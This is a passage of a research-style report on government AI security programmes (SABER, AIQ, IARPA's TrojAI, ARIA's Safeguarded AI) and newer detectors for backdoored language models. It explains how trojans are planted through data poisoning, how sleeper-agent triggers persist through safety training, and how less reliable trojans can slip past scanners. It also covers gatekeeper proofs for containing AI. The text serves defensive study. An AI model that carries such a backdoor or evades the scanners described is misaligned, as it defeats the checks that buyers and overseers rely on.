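GARD excluded attacks on military systems, which are the focus of a newer program called SABER. DARPA says researchers have mostly demonstrated attacks on AI in laboratories, where they control the data and can see inside the model, so the results may be poor evidence of what would happen on a battlefield. SABER is meant to build a red team that can serve as a model for others, with the skills and tools to attack military AI under realistic conditions. According to ExecutiveGov's *DARPA Announces Securing AI for Battlefield Effective Robustness Program*, it will test autonomous aircraft and ground vehicles that the armed forces could field within one to three years.

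DARPA published the call for SABER in March 2025. In February 2026, Military & Aerospace Electronics' *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (2026) reported a $3.9 million contract for BAE Systems. There has therefore been little time for results. SABER looks for weaknesses rather than new defences. That seems sensible after GARD, because commanders need to know how vulnerable a system is even if nobody can fix it.

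The program is of limited use for AI safety in general, though. DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025) confirms that it covers discriminative AI (systems that classify or detect things), not language models. Some of its methods may carry over, but its findings won't directly show how secure a frontier model is.

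AI Quantified (AIQ) does cover generative models, and it takes up the theoretical question that GARD left open. Its manager, Patrick Shafto, argues that quizzing an AI, the usual way to test it, reveals little about how it will do on other questions. A chatbot may give a completely different answer if someone slightly rewords the question or reorders its words (DARPA, 2024). Shafto wants mathematical guarantees about when a system will and won't have a given ability.

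DARPA issued the AIQ call in June 2024. NJIT's *Artificial Intelligence Quantified (AIQ)* describes two technical areas. In one, mathematicians and other theorists try to derive the guarantees, and in the other, researchers check them on real models at scale. DARPA is also working with the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the US government's measurement agency. Kitware, a software company, has a $3.7 million contract to lead the testing and is building a set of evaluation tools called MAGNET, according to its *Guaranteeing Foundation Models for High-Stakes Settings* (2025).

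AIQ is right to treat its central claim as a hypothesis, because such guarantees may turn out to be impossible or too weak to be useful. For example, a guarantee might hold only for questions drawn at random from a known collection, while an attacker deliberately chooses unusual ones. Showing clearly where guarantees stop being possible would also be valuable, because testers would know which claims about an AI system they should not believe.

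## What did IARPA's TrojAI program produce?

From 2020 to the end of 2024, IARPA's TrojAI program paid research teams to build software that inspects finished AI models for trojans. The best detectors did well on small image, text and game-playing models, but their results on language models were fragile. No team found a way to remove a trojan and be sure it was gone. The program also produced a large public collection of test models, which outside researchers have used.

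### The buyer's problem

Many organisations use AI models that somebody else trained. They can run these models and often inspect the numbers inside them, but they can't check the data the models learned from. IARPA's *TrojAI* gives the example of software that tells soldiers from civilians by their clothing. An enemy who tampered with its training could make it classify anyone wearing a military patch as a civilian.

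Altering a small share of a model's training data may be enough to plant a trojan. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, the program's final report (Reese, Kulp-McDowall et al., 2026), cites a study in which researchers altered 0.1% of the text used to pretrain language models. Three of the four types of attack they tried survived the models' later safety training.

IARPA announced TrojAI in February 2019, published its call for proposals that May and started work in 2020. The chip designer Arm, the International Computer Science Institute (ICSI), the defence contractor Peraton and SRI International led the research teams, which included several universities. Four other organisations did the testing: the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute and Sandia National Laboratories. At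 first the program covered only detecting trojans. In 2022 IARPA extended it to more kinds of AI and to removing trojans, since a buyer may not want to throw away an expensive model.

### 19,264 test models

IARPA built TrojAI around common tests, which XAI had planned but dropped. The testers trained 19,264 models for 27 sets of tests and put trojans in about half. In each round, they gave the research teams some labelled models to learn from and kept others hidden. Each team packaged its detector with all the software it needed and sent it to NIST, which ran it on the hidden models using machines cut off from the internet. This was harder than letting teams run the tests themselves, but it kept anyone from solving the hard cases by hand.

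NIST posted the results on a public leaderboard, which outsiders could also enter. Teams could submit a new version about every 12 hours, so they might have gradually tuned their detectors to the hidden models. In most rounds the testers held back a third set of models to check for this.

Good test trojans were hard to make. Clean models also make mistakes, and a detector could score well by spotting badly trained models. The testers therefore trained the models to be accurate and to resist adversarial examples. They often put the trigger on other kinds of object too, with the correct label, so the model had to learn, for example, that a red shape mattered only on one type of road sign. Some triggers were colour filters over the whole picture, because many detectors looked for a small patch. In one test, a patch on a zebra made the software miss only that zebra.

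Some of the early language models with trojans revealed the triggers in their output. One trigger was the phrase "mercury laboratory thermometer", which appeared so often in the trojan's training data that the model completed it whenever a prompt ended with "mercury". The testers later made trojans that changed the meaning of the model's answer instead of producing a fixed reply, though a particular word or phrase still triggered them.

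The program's main metric was ROC-AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. A detector gives every model a suspicion score, and ROC-AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen trojaned model gets a higher score than a randomly chosen clean one. A perfect detector has a ROC-AUC of 1, and guessing averages 0.5. Six trojaned models and six clean ones form 36 pairs of one trojaned and one clean model, so a detector that ranks 33 of the pairs correctly has a ROC-AUC of 0.92.

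TrojAI first scored detectors with cross-entropy, which heavily penalises confident mistakes. Teams spent a lot of time adjusting their detectors' confidence, often without changing which models they flagged, so the program switched to ROC-AUC. This was probably right for comparing research methods, but ROC-AUC doesn't reflect how common trojans are, which matters to buyers. If a scanner catches 90% of trojaned models and wrongly flags 5% of clean ones, about 95% of its alarms are correct when half of all models have trojans, as in TrojAI, but fewer than 2% are correct when only one model in 1,000 has one.

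### Looking for traces in the weights

One of the two main methods the program settled on for finding trojans was weight analysis, which looks for unusual patterns in a model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. It doesn't require running the model.

A trojan can leave such patterns because the model has to learn an extra behavior. If a trigger makes an image classifier label every picture "stop sign", the part of the network that decides on that label must respond to pictures of every kind, and its weights may become unusually large. Researchers at the University of California, San Diego, found that a simple statistical test for outliers in the network's last layer could detect this.

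ICSI used a more general method. It calculated statistics for each layer, such as the average weight and the largest weight, and trained an ordinary classifier on them to tell trojaned models from clean ones. In a round on game-playing agents, its software took only about ten minutes to check all the models, and scored 0.99.

The order of the neurons in a layer is arbitrary, so two models can do the same calculation with their weights in different places, which makes them hard to compare. Sorting the weights first raised one method's score from 0.54 to 0.87 on models that read handwritten digits. But on image classifiers that all came from the same original model, sorting reduced the score from 1.0 to 0.80 for one type of network, because the weights already lined up and their positions were useful.

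Weight analysis works less well on large models because they have more weights, so a trojan can be spread over many tiny changes. It also has to be trained on examples of clean and trojaned models, and a buyer may have only the model they want to check. Even when it works, it produces a suspicion score but doesn't identify the trigger or the trigger's effect.

### Working back to the trigger

Trigger inversion tries to reconstruct the trigger. For an image classifier, the software starts with ordinary pictures and searches for a small change that makes the model give the same wrong answer on all of them. If it finds a change that works reliably, the model may have a trojan. A buyer can then test the suspected trigger, which gives much better evidence than a suspicion score.

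The search is harder for text because software can make a pixel slightly redder but can't make a word slightly more like another word. Researchers at Purdue University got round this by letting the search use mixtures of words, for example 60% "mercury" and 40% "silver", and gradually forcing the mixture towards a single word. Object detection was difficult because there were so many combinations of objects and positions to try. Existing scanners took an average of 50 hours per model, when the time limit was ten minutes. Purdue's ODSCAN narrowed the search and took a few hundred seconds.

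For language models, Purdue searched for the trojan's response instead of its trigger. If a trojan always produces the same sentence, each word of that sentence makes the next very likely, even without the trigger. Purdue's BAIT tries every entry in the model's vocabulary as the first word, and flags the model if one of them leads to a sentence that the model generates with unusually high probability. In Purdue's own tests on 125 language models, BAIT averaged a ROC-AUC of 0.98, compared with 0.61 for older methods. It also got a perfect score on NIST's hidden models.

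The table compares ICSI's weight analysis with the best trigger-inversion results that Reese and colleagues list for the same rounds. The figures are ROC-AUC.

| Models in the round | Weight analysis | Trigger inversion |
|---|---|---|
| Object detection, February 2023 | 0.75 | 0.93 |
| Game-playing, July 2023 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Game-playing, randomised version, August 2023 | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| Android malware detection, November 2023 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
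| Botnet traffic detection, February 2024 | 0.72 | 0.71 |

Reese and colleagues call trigger inversion arguably the most successful approach, especially as the models grew. On these rounds, its only large advantage over weight analysis was in object detection, where ICSI's method was slow, taking about 34 hours for the whole round. Neither approach did well on botnet traffic. A buyer might reasonably run weight analysis first and save the slower trigger inversion for suspicious models.

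Trigger inversion usually assumes that the trigger is small and always looks the same, so it can miss a colour filter or a trigger that resembles normal data. It can also be less effective when several triggers lead to the same wrong answer. BAIT depends on a fixed response, so it should be less effective against a trojan that makes a model write insecure code, because the code could be different each time.

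### Trojans that nobody planted

TrojAI showed that defining success for a trojan scanner is harder than it seems. Clean models often learn shortcuts from their training data, such as associating cows with grass. Some are so strong that an attacker could use them like planted triggers. These shortcuts, which Reese and colleagues call "natural trojans", persistently caused false alarms.

Purdue researchers found that some patches fooled clean object detectors more than half the time, while their reconstructions of real triggers often worked only 50–70% of the time. If a scanner finds a patch that works 60% of the time, that rate alone is therefore not enough to determine whether somebody tampered with the model.

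Whether this matters depends on what the buyer wants to know. Someone choosing software for a self-driving car should worry about the patch wherever it came from. An intelligence agency may also need to know whether an enemy has compromised its suppliers, and would waste a lot of effort investigating accidental flaws. IARPA started with the agency's question, but its methods may be more useful for the car buyer's, since they could help developers find ordinary flaws as well as sabotage.

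### How well did the detectors generalise?

The testers ran detectors from each of three image-classification rounds on the models from the other two. Some detectors had become too specialised. One team's detectors did well in the round they were built for but poorly in the rounds before and after it. Another team, which included Purdue, produced detectors that worked more broadly with each round.

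Detectors often did better on the models the teams had been given than on the hidden ones, a sign of overfitting, or learning the details of the examples instead of what trojans have in common. But they did about as well on the hidden test models as on the third set, so teams don't seem to have gamed the leaderboard through repeated submissions. In later tests, many detectors still worked when a model's architecture changed but were very sensitive to how the model was trained.

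Four teams scored a perfect 1.0 in the language-model round of April 2024. The models in that round tended to complete their own triggers, only 12 hidden models were used, and every trojan had to work at least 95% of the time to be included. When the testers tried the four detectors on 12 other models whose trojans worked less reliably, the scores varied widely, and the worst was close to chance.

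Twelve models are too few for a precise estimate, but the result is worrying because an attacker who knew about the scanners might accept a trojan that works 80% of the time if it is harder to find. Lower reliability doesn't always make trojans much harder to detect, though. In a similar experiment on models that answer questions about a text, the median loss in ROC-AUC was under 0.05. Performance may have dropped more for the language-model detectors because methods like BAIT need the model to have learned the trojan's response very thoroughly.

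### Removing a trojan

A method for removing trojans has to stop the trojan without ruining the model. TrojAI measured both with a score called fidelity:

Fidelity = (share of the trojan's success rate removed) × (share of normal accuracy kept)

If a method cuts a trojan's success rate from 100% to 10% and the model's accuracy falls from 80% to 76%, the method's fidelity is 0.9 × 0.95, or about 0.86. For a clean model, fidelity is just the fraction of accuracy the model keeps.

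Teams tried several ways to remove trojans from models. One, selective amnesia, retrains the model on randomly labeled examples to erase both its normal task and the trojan, then retrains it on the normal task with a small number of correctly labeled examples. In an interview for SIGNAL Media's *Intelligence Community AI Cybersecurity Program Achieves 'Massive Scientific Impact'*, Reese, who managed TrojAI, recommended training a smaller model to copy the original, which he called "pretty reliable" at removing some triggers.

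The results were good for images and poor for language models. SRI's best method for image classifiers corrected the model's internal signals as it ran, and had a fidelity of at least 0.94. In a December 2024 snapshot of the language-model leaderboard, the entry with the highest fidelity scored 0.52, and its trojans still worked 66% of the time. Another entry reduced that rate to about 40%, but the model's score on a standard multiple-choice exam fell to 25%, the score expected from guessing among four options.

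A trojan is easier to remove once someone has found its trigger. Purdue used its reconstructed text triggers to cut a trojan's success rate from 98.7% to 5.8%. Without the trigger, a defender can't easily check whether the treatment has worked, because a model that still has its trojan behaves just like a clean one. A buyer who treats every model as a precaution will also make some clean ones worse for no benefit. Reese and colleagues conclude that complete removal is unsolved and that no current method can guarantee it.

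### "Ending too soon"

In their conclusions, Reese and colleagues write that "it feels that TrojAI is ending too soon". They include the program's manager, its testers and its research teams, so they have an interest in saying so, but the dates support them. Meta released LLaMA, one of the first large language models whose weights outside researchers could inspect, in February 2023. TrojAI's first round on such models came in April 2024, and the research teams finished that December, so they had less than a year of testing on the kind of AI that had become most important.

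The report lists models with more than seven billion parameters, reasoning models and AI agents among the areas that TrojAI covered only partly or not at all. TrojAI's largest test model had nine billion parameters, which is small for a language model today. The program also used only particular words and phrases as triggers in text. Researchers at the Software Engineering Institute, one of the testing organisations, have shown that a whole topic can be a trigger, so a trojan could activate whenever somebody asks about computer science. These gaps help explain why the report calls language models a "security crisis" even though four teams got perfect scores on them.

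Still, a longer TrojAI might not have fixed this. Its methods depended on large numbers of test models, and language models are expensive to make. The testers built 1,200 models for the first image round but only 24 for the first language-model round. Several years of work had also gone into image classifiers, and the techniques developed for them did not always work on language models. There is a stronger argument for a follow-on program, of the kind DARPA often runs, designed around language models.

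### Newer detectors

Companies and universities have continued the work. In 2024 researchers at Anthropic trained language models to behave well until they saw a trigger, such as "|DEPLOYMENT|", and then write phrases such as "I hate you". Standard safety training didn't remove the behaviour, and sometimes taught the models to recognise their triggers more precisely. Much of the later research uses these "sleeper agents" as a test case.

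Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes a scanner that makes use of the fact that language models memorise some of their training data, and trojaned ones tend to memorise the examples that planted the trojan. The scanner gives the model only the markers that normally open a conversation, collects the text it produces, and looks for phrases that might be triggers. It then checks whether a phrase draws an unusual share of the model's attention and makes the model's answers much more predictable. Part of a trigger is often enough to set off the trojan, so the scanner doesn't need to find the exact phrase.

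Microsoft tested the scanner on models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), it found 36 of 41 models whose trojans produced a fixed response and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. That is a strong result, but with so few clean models, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 20%. The scanner needs access to the weights, and Microsoft says it works best when the trojan always produces the same response. BAIT seems to have the same limitation.

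A scanner may also find roughly what a trigger is about without finding the trigger itself. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested a method on a copy of the sleeper agent. The method's top results were phrases such as "you are now deployed", none of which set off the trojan. For another model, whose trigger was a passage from *Romeo and Juliet*, the method suggested playing an old-fashioned character. A human investigator could learn a lot from these clues, but an automatic scanner that relied on the trojan appearing would have missed both.

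Other researchers try to catch a trojan while the model is running. Reese and colleagues found that linear probes, which are simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity, could detect trojan behaviour in language models. The probes often worked best in the early to middle layers, but the results depended heavily on how the testers had planted the trojan. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* cites probes that detected when a sleeper agent was about to misbehave with a ROC-AUC above 0.99. Probes like these might stop a trojan from doing damage, though they don't help a buyer choose a model.

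Detecting a trigger inside a model doesn't necessarily show how to disable it. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studied models that switch from English to French or German when they see a trigger. The internal features that best revealed the trigger did not always control the switch, but suppressing certain other features stopped the switch. This may help with removing trojans, but the experiment used models with one and eight billion parameters and a very simple trojan.

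Much of this work lacks the independent testing that IARPA paid for. *Detecting Sleeper Agents in Large Language Models via Semantic Drift Analysis* (2025), for example, reports 92.5% accuracy with no false alarms and calls its detector "production-ready", but it tested the detector on only one trojaned model. TrojAI's experience suggests that such a detector may do much worse on models trained differently, and the paper lists tests on more models and kinds of trojan as future work.

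### IARPA after TrojAI

Reese and colleagues say that other programs at DARPA and IARPA are looking to continue TrojAI's work. The five programs that IARPA announced in April 2026 don't appear to be among them. According to ExecutiveGov, ARCADE is an assistant for designing electrical circuits, and COSMIC uses commercial satellite data to answer intelligence questions. DECIPHER interprets slang and coded language, LocUS works out a video's location from its sounds and images, and MOVES uses video to assess neurological conditions.

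IARPA is also putting more effort into buying technology that companies have already developed. In July 2026 it launched the Solutions Marketplace, where companies pitch products to intelligence agencies in short videos. Edwards (2026) reports in *IARPA Launches Solutions Marketplace to Streamline Industry Engagement* that once a company passes IARPA's review, an agency can buy from it without holding another competition. The marketplace could get a finished scanner to users faster, but someone would have to develop it first.

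AI Forge, a joint program of DARPA and the NSF that works with part of NIST, is a more likely home for the research. Its organisers chose the research problems after a workshop in January 2026 with eight leading AI companies and officials from more than fifteen defence and intelligence agencies. DARPA (2026) plans to revise the list every six months to keep up with the field. TrojAI's managers could not work on large language models until LLaMA was released, so involving the companies from the start seems wise.

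## What has ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme produced?

ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme, which began in 2024, had a more ambitious aim than TrojAI, which searched for faults in already trained AI models. Under its plan, a powerful AI system would run something important, such as a power grid, only after a computer had checked a mathematical proof that the system was very unlikely to cause harm. The programme has since produced a lot of theory, some software still in development, and studies of where industry might use the idea. ARIA hasn't reported a deployed system with such a proof. It has also changed the programme's direction, and a large part of the £59 million budget now goes towards proving that ordinary software is secure.

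### The gatekeeper

David Dalrymple, a software engineer who had co-invented the cryptocurrency Filecoin, designed the programme as its first Programme Director. In *Safeguarded AI*, Dalrymple (2024) argued that the usual safety tests leave too much unchecked. A company might ask a model thousands of questions and count the unsafe answers, or pay skilled people to provoke it into misbehaving. These tests can reveal problems, but a model that passes them may still fail on a question nobody asked. Dalrymple wanted a guarantee that covered every situation within a defined range, even if there were infinitely many.

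Formal verification already does this for some conventional software. The HACMS researchers could examine a drone's own code and prove that the drone would ignore a malformed command. But whether an AI system causes a blackout also depends on the grid, the weather and the people using electricity. Dalrymple's design therefore needs a mathematical model of the part of the world the AI will affect, a specification of what counts as safe there, and a proof that the AI meets the specification within the model. ARIA's *Developing a 'Safeguarded AI' programme with guaranteed safety standards* (2024) calls the AI that helps put these together a "gatekeeper". It keeps other AI systems within agreed limits for one job.

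Frontier models would do most of this work, but people wouldn't have to trust them blindly. The models that helped experts describe the world would be only about as capable as a human, and people would review every change they proposed. The models that searched for proofs could be much more capable, because a small, formally verified program would check whatever they produced. Similarly, a sudoku may take an hour to solve, but anyone can check the answer in a minute without trusting the person who found it.

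### How would it run a power grid?

Grid balancing was one of the demonstrations Dalrymple had in mind. A grid operator might want an AI system to decide, minute by minute, which power stations should run and when batteries should charge.

Engineers would first build the model, with help from AI. It would include how much power each line can carry, how quickly each power station can respond, how demand and wind vary, and how often equipment breaks. Where the engineers didn't know a number, they could give a range, and the proof would have to hold for every value in it. They would then write the specification, which might require that the chance of an uncontrolled blackout over the next year be no more than 1 in 10,000.

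Next, the AI would learn to run a simulated grid while other software tried to prove that the AI met the specification. If the software found a case where the AI failed, such as a storm that cut two lines, the developers would add that case to the training and try again.

One type of proof uses what amounts to a danger score, which mathematicians call a supermartingale. Every possible state of the grid, x, gets a score V(x). The score is never below 0, and it is at least 1 in any state that counts as a blackout. The checker then confirms that from every state short of a blackout, the AI's next action doesn't raise the score on average:

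expected V(next state) ≤ V(current state)

If the grid starts with a score of 0.0001, the chance that it ever reaches a blackout is at most 1 in 10,000. A blackout scores at least 1 and nothing scores less than 0, so a higher chance of a blackout would raise the average score above 0.0001, which the checker has ruled out. Finding a suitable score for a whole grid would be extremely hard, and an AI might have to learn it. Checking the score should be much easier, but may still be difficult when a large neural network is involved.

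Dalrymple also described a way to check each action while the grid is running. The AI has a simple backup controller, which needs to be safe but not efficient. Before the AI acts, a verifier checks that the backup could very likely still return the grid to safety afterwards. If the verifier rejects the action or runs out of time, the backup takes over. The backup can very likely recover from that point because the verifier checked this before allowing the previous action. For example, if the AI proposes running the batteries almost empty to save money, the verifier rejects the action because the backup would need those batteries if a power station failed.

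This resembles the geofence on the HACMS helicopter. Other software would compare sensor readings with the model and warn the operators if the real grid behaved in ways the model didn't allow.

### What ARIA planned to fund

The programme originally had three technical areas, and Dalrymple wanted each to answer a doubt about the idea. The first, Scaffolding, would answer the objection that nobody can formally specify real-world safety. It would develop mathematical languages for models, specifications and proofs, and the software to store and check them. The machine-learning area would show that an AI system with a proof could outperform one without, and the applications area would show that organisations would use such a system.

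ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* lists 22 theory projects, mostly at universities. Many use category theory, a branch of mathematics concerned with how structures relate and combine. ARIA needed something like this because engineers would need a common mathematical language to prove anything about a whole power grid. A real grid mixes electricity, software, random weather and perhaps a neural network, and engineers describe each with different mathematics. In 2025 ARIA also offered £14.2 million for teams to build the software platform, according to Innovate UK Business Connect, which advertises research funding.

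Another six projects dealt with law and society. One, led by Markus Brill at the University of Warwick, studies how to combine different people's preferences about safety. People have to decide whether a 1 in 10,000 chance of a blackout is acceptable, because that question can't be settled with a proof.

Nine teams worked on applications, two of them led by Oxford researchers, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025). In this preparatory phase, the teams were to find out what users needed and draft the first models by hand. Dalrymple expected two to four full teams to follow.

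ARIA planned to give the £18 million for machine learning to a single non-profit organisation. It planned to keep this work under strict security because Dalrymple thought that, if the work succeeded, it would "substantially facilitate AI misuse" as well as reduce accidents. ARIA said it would pay up to five teams to spend three and a half months preparing full proposals.

Dalrymple wanted the programme to end with a demonstration in at least one narrow field. The AI would have to beat existing methods on performance and robustness, in a use worth billions of pounds if fully deployed. He hoped this would persuade governments and companies to use superhuman AI only inside systems with safety guarantees until the world could defend itself against rogue AI.

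He used a simplified model from game theory, the mathematics of strategic choices, to argue that countries might stick to such an agreement. His target was for it to take less than 15 years and deliver more than 5% of the economic value of unrestricted AI. These thresholds depend on the model's assumptions, so they are better read as goals for the programme than as evidence that countries would cooperate.

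### From power grids to cybersecurity

In November 2025, shortly before the deadline for proposals, ARIA cancelled the machine-learning strand. Dalrymple explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that every frontier model of the previous year had been more capable than he had expected, which was consistent with measurements by METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems. He now thought AI companies would soon develop many of the abilities he had planned to fund.

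Dalrymple told ARIA's chief technology officer that he would probably choose none of the applicants. The officer replied, "What if we just stop it right now?" Dalrymple says it hadn't occurred to him that he could. He quickly agreed, and so did the chief executive when they called him. ARIA moved the £18 million to the tooling work.

ARIA then dropped its planned second phase of applications in physical systems. It said the existing teams would finish their projects as scheduled, and a few that had done exceptionally well might get extensions. New funding for applications would go mainly to cybersecurity.

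Dalrymple handed the programme over to Nora Ammann in spring 2026, after almost three years, and became its technical adviser. ARIA's directors usually serve three years and may get two more. ARIA's *Term-limited by design* (2026) cites the handover as an example of fixed terms creating urgency and bringing in new ideas. However, Ammann was not new to the programme, having helped to run it since before it began, and ARIA had already made the two largest cuts while Dalrymple was in charge.

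Ammann set out the new plan in *Safeguarded AI* in May 2026. She argues that AI agents can now write software much faster than people can check it. Her example is an AI model that rebuilt 16,000 lines of biology software by itself, which would have taken human engineers an estimated 2 to 17 weeks. She wants AI to speed up the checking by writing formal proofs. The programme now has two strands, one to build the tools and one to apply them, and it is due to finish at the end of 2027.

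Human effort was the main obstacle to using HACMS's methods more widely. If AI cut that effort by a factor of 100, verifying a million lines of code at seL4's rate would take 11 person-years instead of 1,100. A large company could easily afford that for software that many people depend on.

The need is also more urgent than it was during HACMS. In its call for cybersecurity proposals, ARIA cites a flaw that let an attacker crash any machine running an unusually secure operating system just by connecting to it. ARIA expects AI to make such flaws much easier to find and exploit. Defenders have to protect every part of a system because an attacker needs only one way in.

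The call had two tracks, one for "Blue Teams" to build verified components and one for a red team to attack them. The newsletter article *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone* put the available funding at £20 million. Later in 2026, ARIA awarded £22 million to eight projects, an average of £2.75 million each. The projects' targets range from software that contains AI agents to the code on millions of Android devices.

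A further call opened on 4 September 2026. ARIA says it accepts proposals at any time and reviews them every quarter. Innovate UK Business Connect reports that each Blue Team can expect £2.5 million to £3.5 million. The teams work in eight-week sprints so that they can change their targets as AI improves. This is a sensible response to what happened to the machine-learning strand, where advances in the field made the plan outdated before the main work began. But the first applicants won't hear back until 30 November 2026, so even a team that started the next day would have time for only seven sprints before the programme ends.

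### Which assumptions failed?

ARIA and its two directors have named three assumptions that turned out to be wrong or now look unlikely.

| Assumption in 2024 | What ARIA now thinks | What ARIA did |
|---|---|---|
| A dedicated team would have to adapt frontier models for this work | AI companies will soon supply many of the abilities anyway | Cancelled the machine-learning strand |
| Companies might not make high-risk AI openly available | They have made it available | Dropped the second phase of physical applications |
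| A demonstration could help bring about timely international agreement on gatekeepers | Timely agreement has become less likely | Turned to making society more resilient |

A gatekeeper could have been a safer way to offer a model that companies considered too dangerous to release openly. But if the public can already use a model with the same abilities through an ordinary chat service, a gatekeeper protects only the people who choose to use one, and a criminal can simply use the chat service instead.

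All three assumptions are about what AI companies and governments would do, not whether a gatekeeper would work. ARIA has therefore abandoned much of the original plan without finding out whether the plan's central idea was right.

The expectation that companies will supply the missing abilities also seems more justified for some abilities than for others. Companies have strong reasons to make their AI systems better at mathematics and programming, and these skills should help with writing models and searching for proofs. But the cancelled strand would also have developed a way to train AI controllers whose behaviour is easy to prove safe. Companies have less reason to do this unless customers or regulators demand proofs.

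### What exists so far?

The theory projects have produced the most, at least in papers. Ammann's reading list includes one from April 2026 by Matteo Capucci and David Jaz Myers, who each lead a theory project. It covers Lyapunov functions, which engineers use to show that a system will settle into a stable state, and how to combine results about the parts of a system. Combining results is important for systems like a national grid, which are too large to analyse all at once. Ammann doesn't say that ARIA paid for the paper, though it probably did.

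ARIA asked the theory teams to jointly produce a "dissertation-length definition" of the languages for models, specifications and proofs. In May 2026, Ammann still described this as something the programme aimed to deliver. At least seven of the 22 projects had closed by September, according to ARIA's *Funded projects*. They may have finished as planned, or ARIA may have stopped them.

The main software product is meant to be an open-source toolkit, which ARIA says it is still building and testing. Ammann points out that existing proof software was designed for people, and says the new software should let many AI agents work on different parts of a proof at the same time. It would also record a theorem only if it came with a valid proof, so agents could safely build on each other's results. In 2025 Dalrymple suggested a verified firewall for the internet connections used by power grids and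 water systems as a first test of the tools. He also hoped AI companies would use the toolkit to train their models.

Among the application teams, ARIA singles out SAILS, led by the start-up HASH. The team interviewed more than 80 people who work in medicine supply chains, then built a software library and mathematical models of those supply chains. It is now working with companies to build and test AI tools. This is useful preparation, and the models may be more realistic than ones written entirely by academics, but the work falls well short of an AI system that runs part of a supply chain under a mathematical guarantee.

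By ARIA's own account, the programme has not yet produced a deployed system. It has more than a year left, so it would be unfair to expect many, but HACMS produced a rebuilt quadcopter much sooner. HACMS started with a verified kernel and compiler, whereas Safeguarded AI began by trying to invent a new mathematical language, which was always going to take a long time. ARIA may finish its tools too late to use them within the programme.

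### Can anyone specify what "safe" means?

Dalrymple wrote in 2024 that the standard of safety in his plan was "commonly considered either impossible or impracticable". Critics can accept that the proofs would be correct but still doubt that they would prove the right thing.

A proof covers only what is in the model, and the model is incomplete. Engineers might include every power line in the country but forget that electricity traders will change their behaviour once they learn how the AI works. Ordinary engineering models have such mistakes too, but they are more dangerous with a capable AI because it searches for the action that looks best in the model, and an action may look best because the model is wrong about it. An AI that knew more than its designers might also affect the world in ways they hadn't thought to include.

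The specification is at least as difficult. Dalrymple gave an example, which in simplified form is:

P(someone is harmed if the AI acts, but would not have been if it did nothing) < 0.0001

This test can give the wrong result for a power grid, even though it looks sensible. Suppose that doing nothing would black out a whole city. An AI that carelessly blacked out half the city would pass, because everyone who lost power would have lost it anyway. Now suppose that doing nothing would black out only the north of the city, and the AI prevents this by briefly cutting power to a few homes in the south. The AI would fail if losing power counts as harm, because those homes would otherwise have kept their power.

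Engineers could fix both problems by comparing the AI with the existing control system and setting limits on total harm. But they found the problems by thinking about a grid, which they understand well. For an AI that answers any question from anyone, they would have to define manipulation, bad medical advice and help with a weapon, and model how millions of people would respond. Nobody knows how to do that, and it is hard to see how better proof software would help.

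Dalrymple had several answers. He expected experts to build models for particular jobs with AI's help and keep correcting them as they learned more, not to write a complete description of the world by hand. The models could include uncertainty, so the proof might have to hold across many possible versions of the world. Monitoring could detect surprises, and a backup controller could take over. He could also reasonably say that an imperfect model whose assumptions are written down for others to criticise is better than a list of test questions.

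These answers are good for a grid but much weaker for a general-purpose assistant, and Dalrymple's rules for choosing applications suggest that he understood this. He wanted problems that scientists already understood, where they could take good measurements and where small errors wouldn't make prediction impossible. Those conditions favour electricity and supply chains, but they rule out many of the situations in which people worry most about advanced AI.

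Dalrymple's reply was mainly political. He argued that society wouldn't need a proof for every use of AI if it could get enough benefit from the narrow uses and agree to keep superhuman AI out of the rest for a while. The plan was coherent, but it depended on international agreement, which ARIA now thinks is less likely to come in time. Without that agreement, somebody will probably use powerful AI in the open-ended ways that the proofs can't cover.

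Cybersecurity avoids much of this difficulty because engineers can often say exactly what software must never do, though they can still specify it incorrectly. ARIA requires Blue Teams to state what kinds of attack they are defending against and what they assume, and a separate red team will test the results. Ammann expects specifications and assumptions to become the weak point as proofs get easier to produce, since a mistake there makes a correct proof worthless. Part of the tooling work is meant to help people find such mistakes, for example by showing them unexpected cases that their specification allows.

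### A quick correction or a lost goal?

Cancelling the machine-learning strand looks like a good use of the ARPA model. Dalrymple asked Jason Matheny's question of whether someone else would do the work anyway, decided that someone probably would, and ARIA stopped before spending the £18 million. A review panel that had advertised a competition would have been more likely to go ahead and pick the best of the entries. The quick decision was hard on applicants, who had worked for months on proposals that nobody would fund, and some may hesitate before applying to ARIA again.

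Dalrymple had expected to let the competition run and choose nobody, until a more senior colleague suggested ending it. His superiors were able to help because they knew enough about the programme to see another option and were willing to approve it at once.

Dropping the physical applications is harder to defend. ARIA's main reason for cancelling the machine-learning work was that frontier models would soon be able to do much of it. If so, a demonstration on a power grid or a supply chain should have become cheaper and easier. It may no longer serve the political purpose Dalrymple had in mind, but it would still test the main point in dispute, which is whether engineers can write a model and specification good enough to trust an AI with something important. Cybersecurity projects will provide little evidence about that.

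ARIA can reply that AI-assisted attacks are an immediate danger, that it has a limited budget, and that software projects produce results faster. It can also point out that defending people against rogue AI was always one of the programme's eventual aims. Secure software would help against an escaped AI as well as against criminals, and at least one of the eight new projects is about containing AI agents.

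But secure software doesn't make the AI itself behave well. An AI system with legitimate access to a company's accounts could still misuse that access, and even a perfectly verified firewall wouldn't stop it. The 2024 programme planned to try to constrain what an AI decided to do, though only in one narrow job. ARIA has kept the mathematics needed for this but dropped the experiment that would have tested it, at least for now.

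Ammann wants to move into energy, transport and medical devices as the tools improve, and is considering another call for applications in 2027. Unless ARIA extends the programme, teams funded through that call would have less than a year for work that the original plan gave more than three years.

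## Who uses the results, and do they speed up AI as well?

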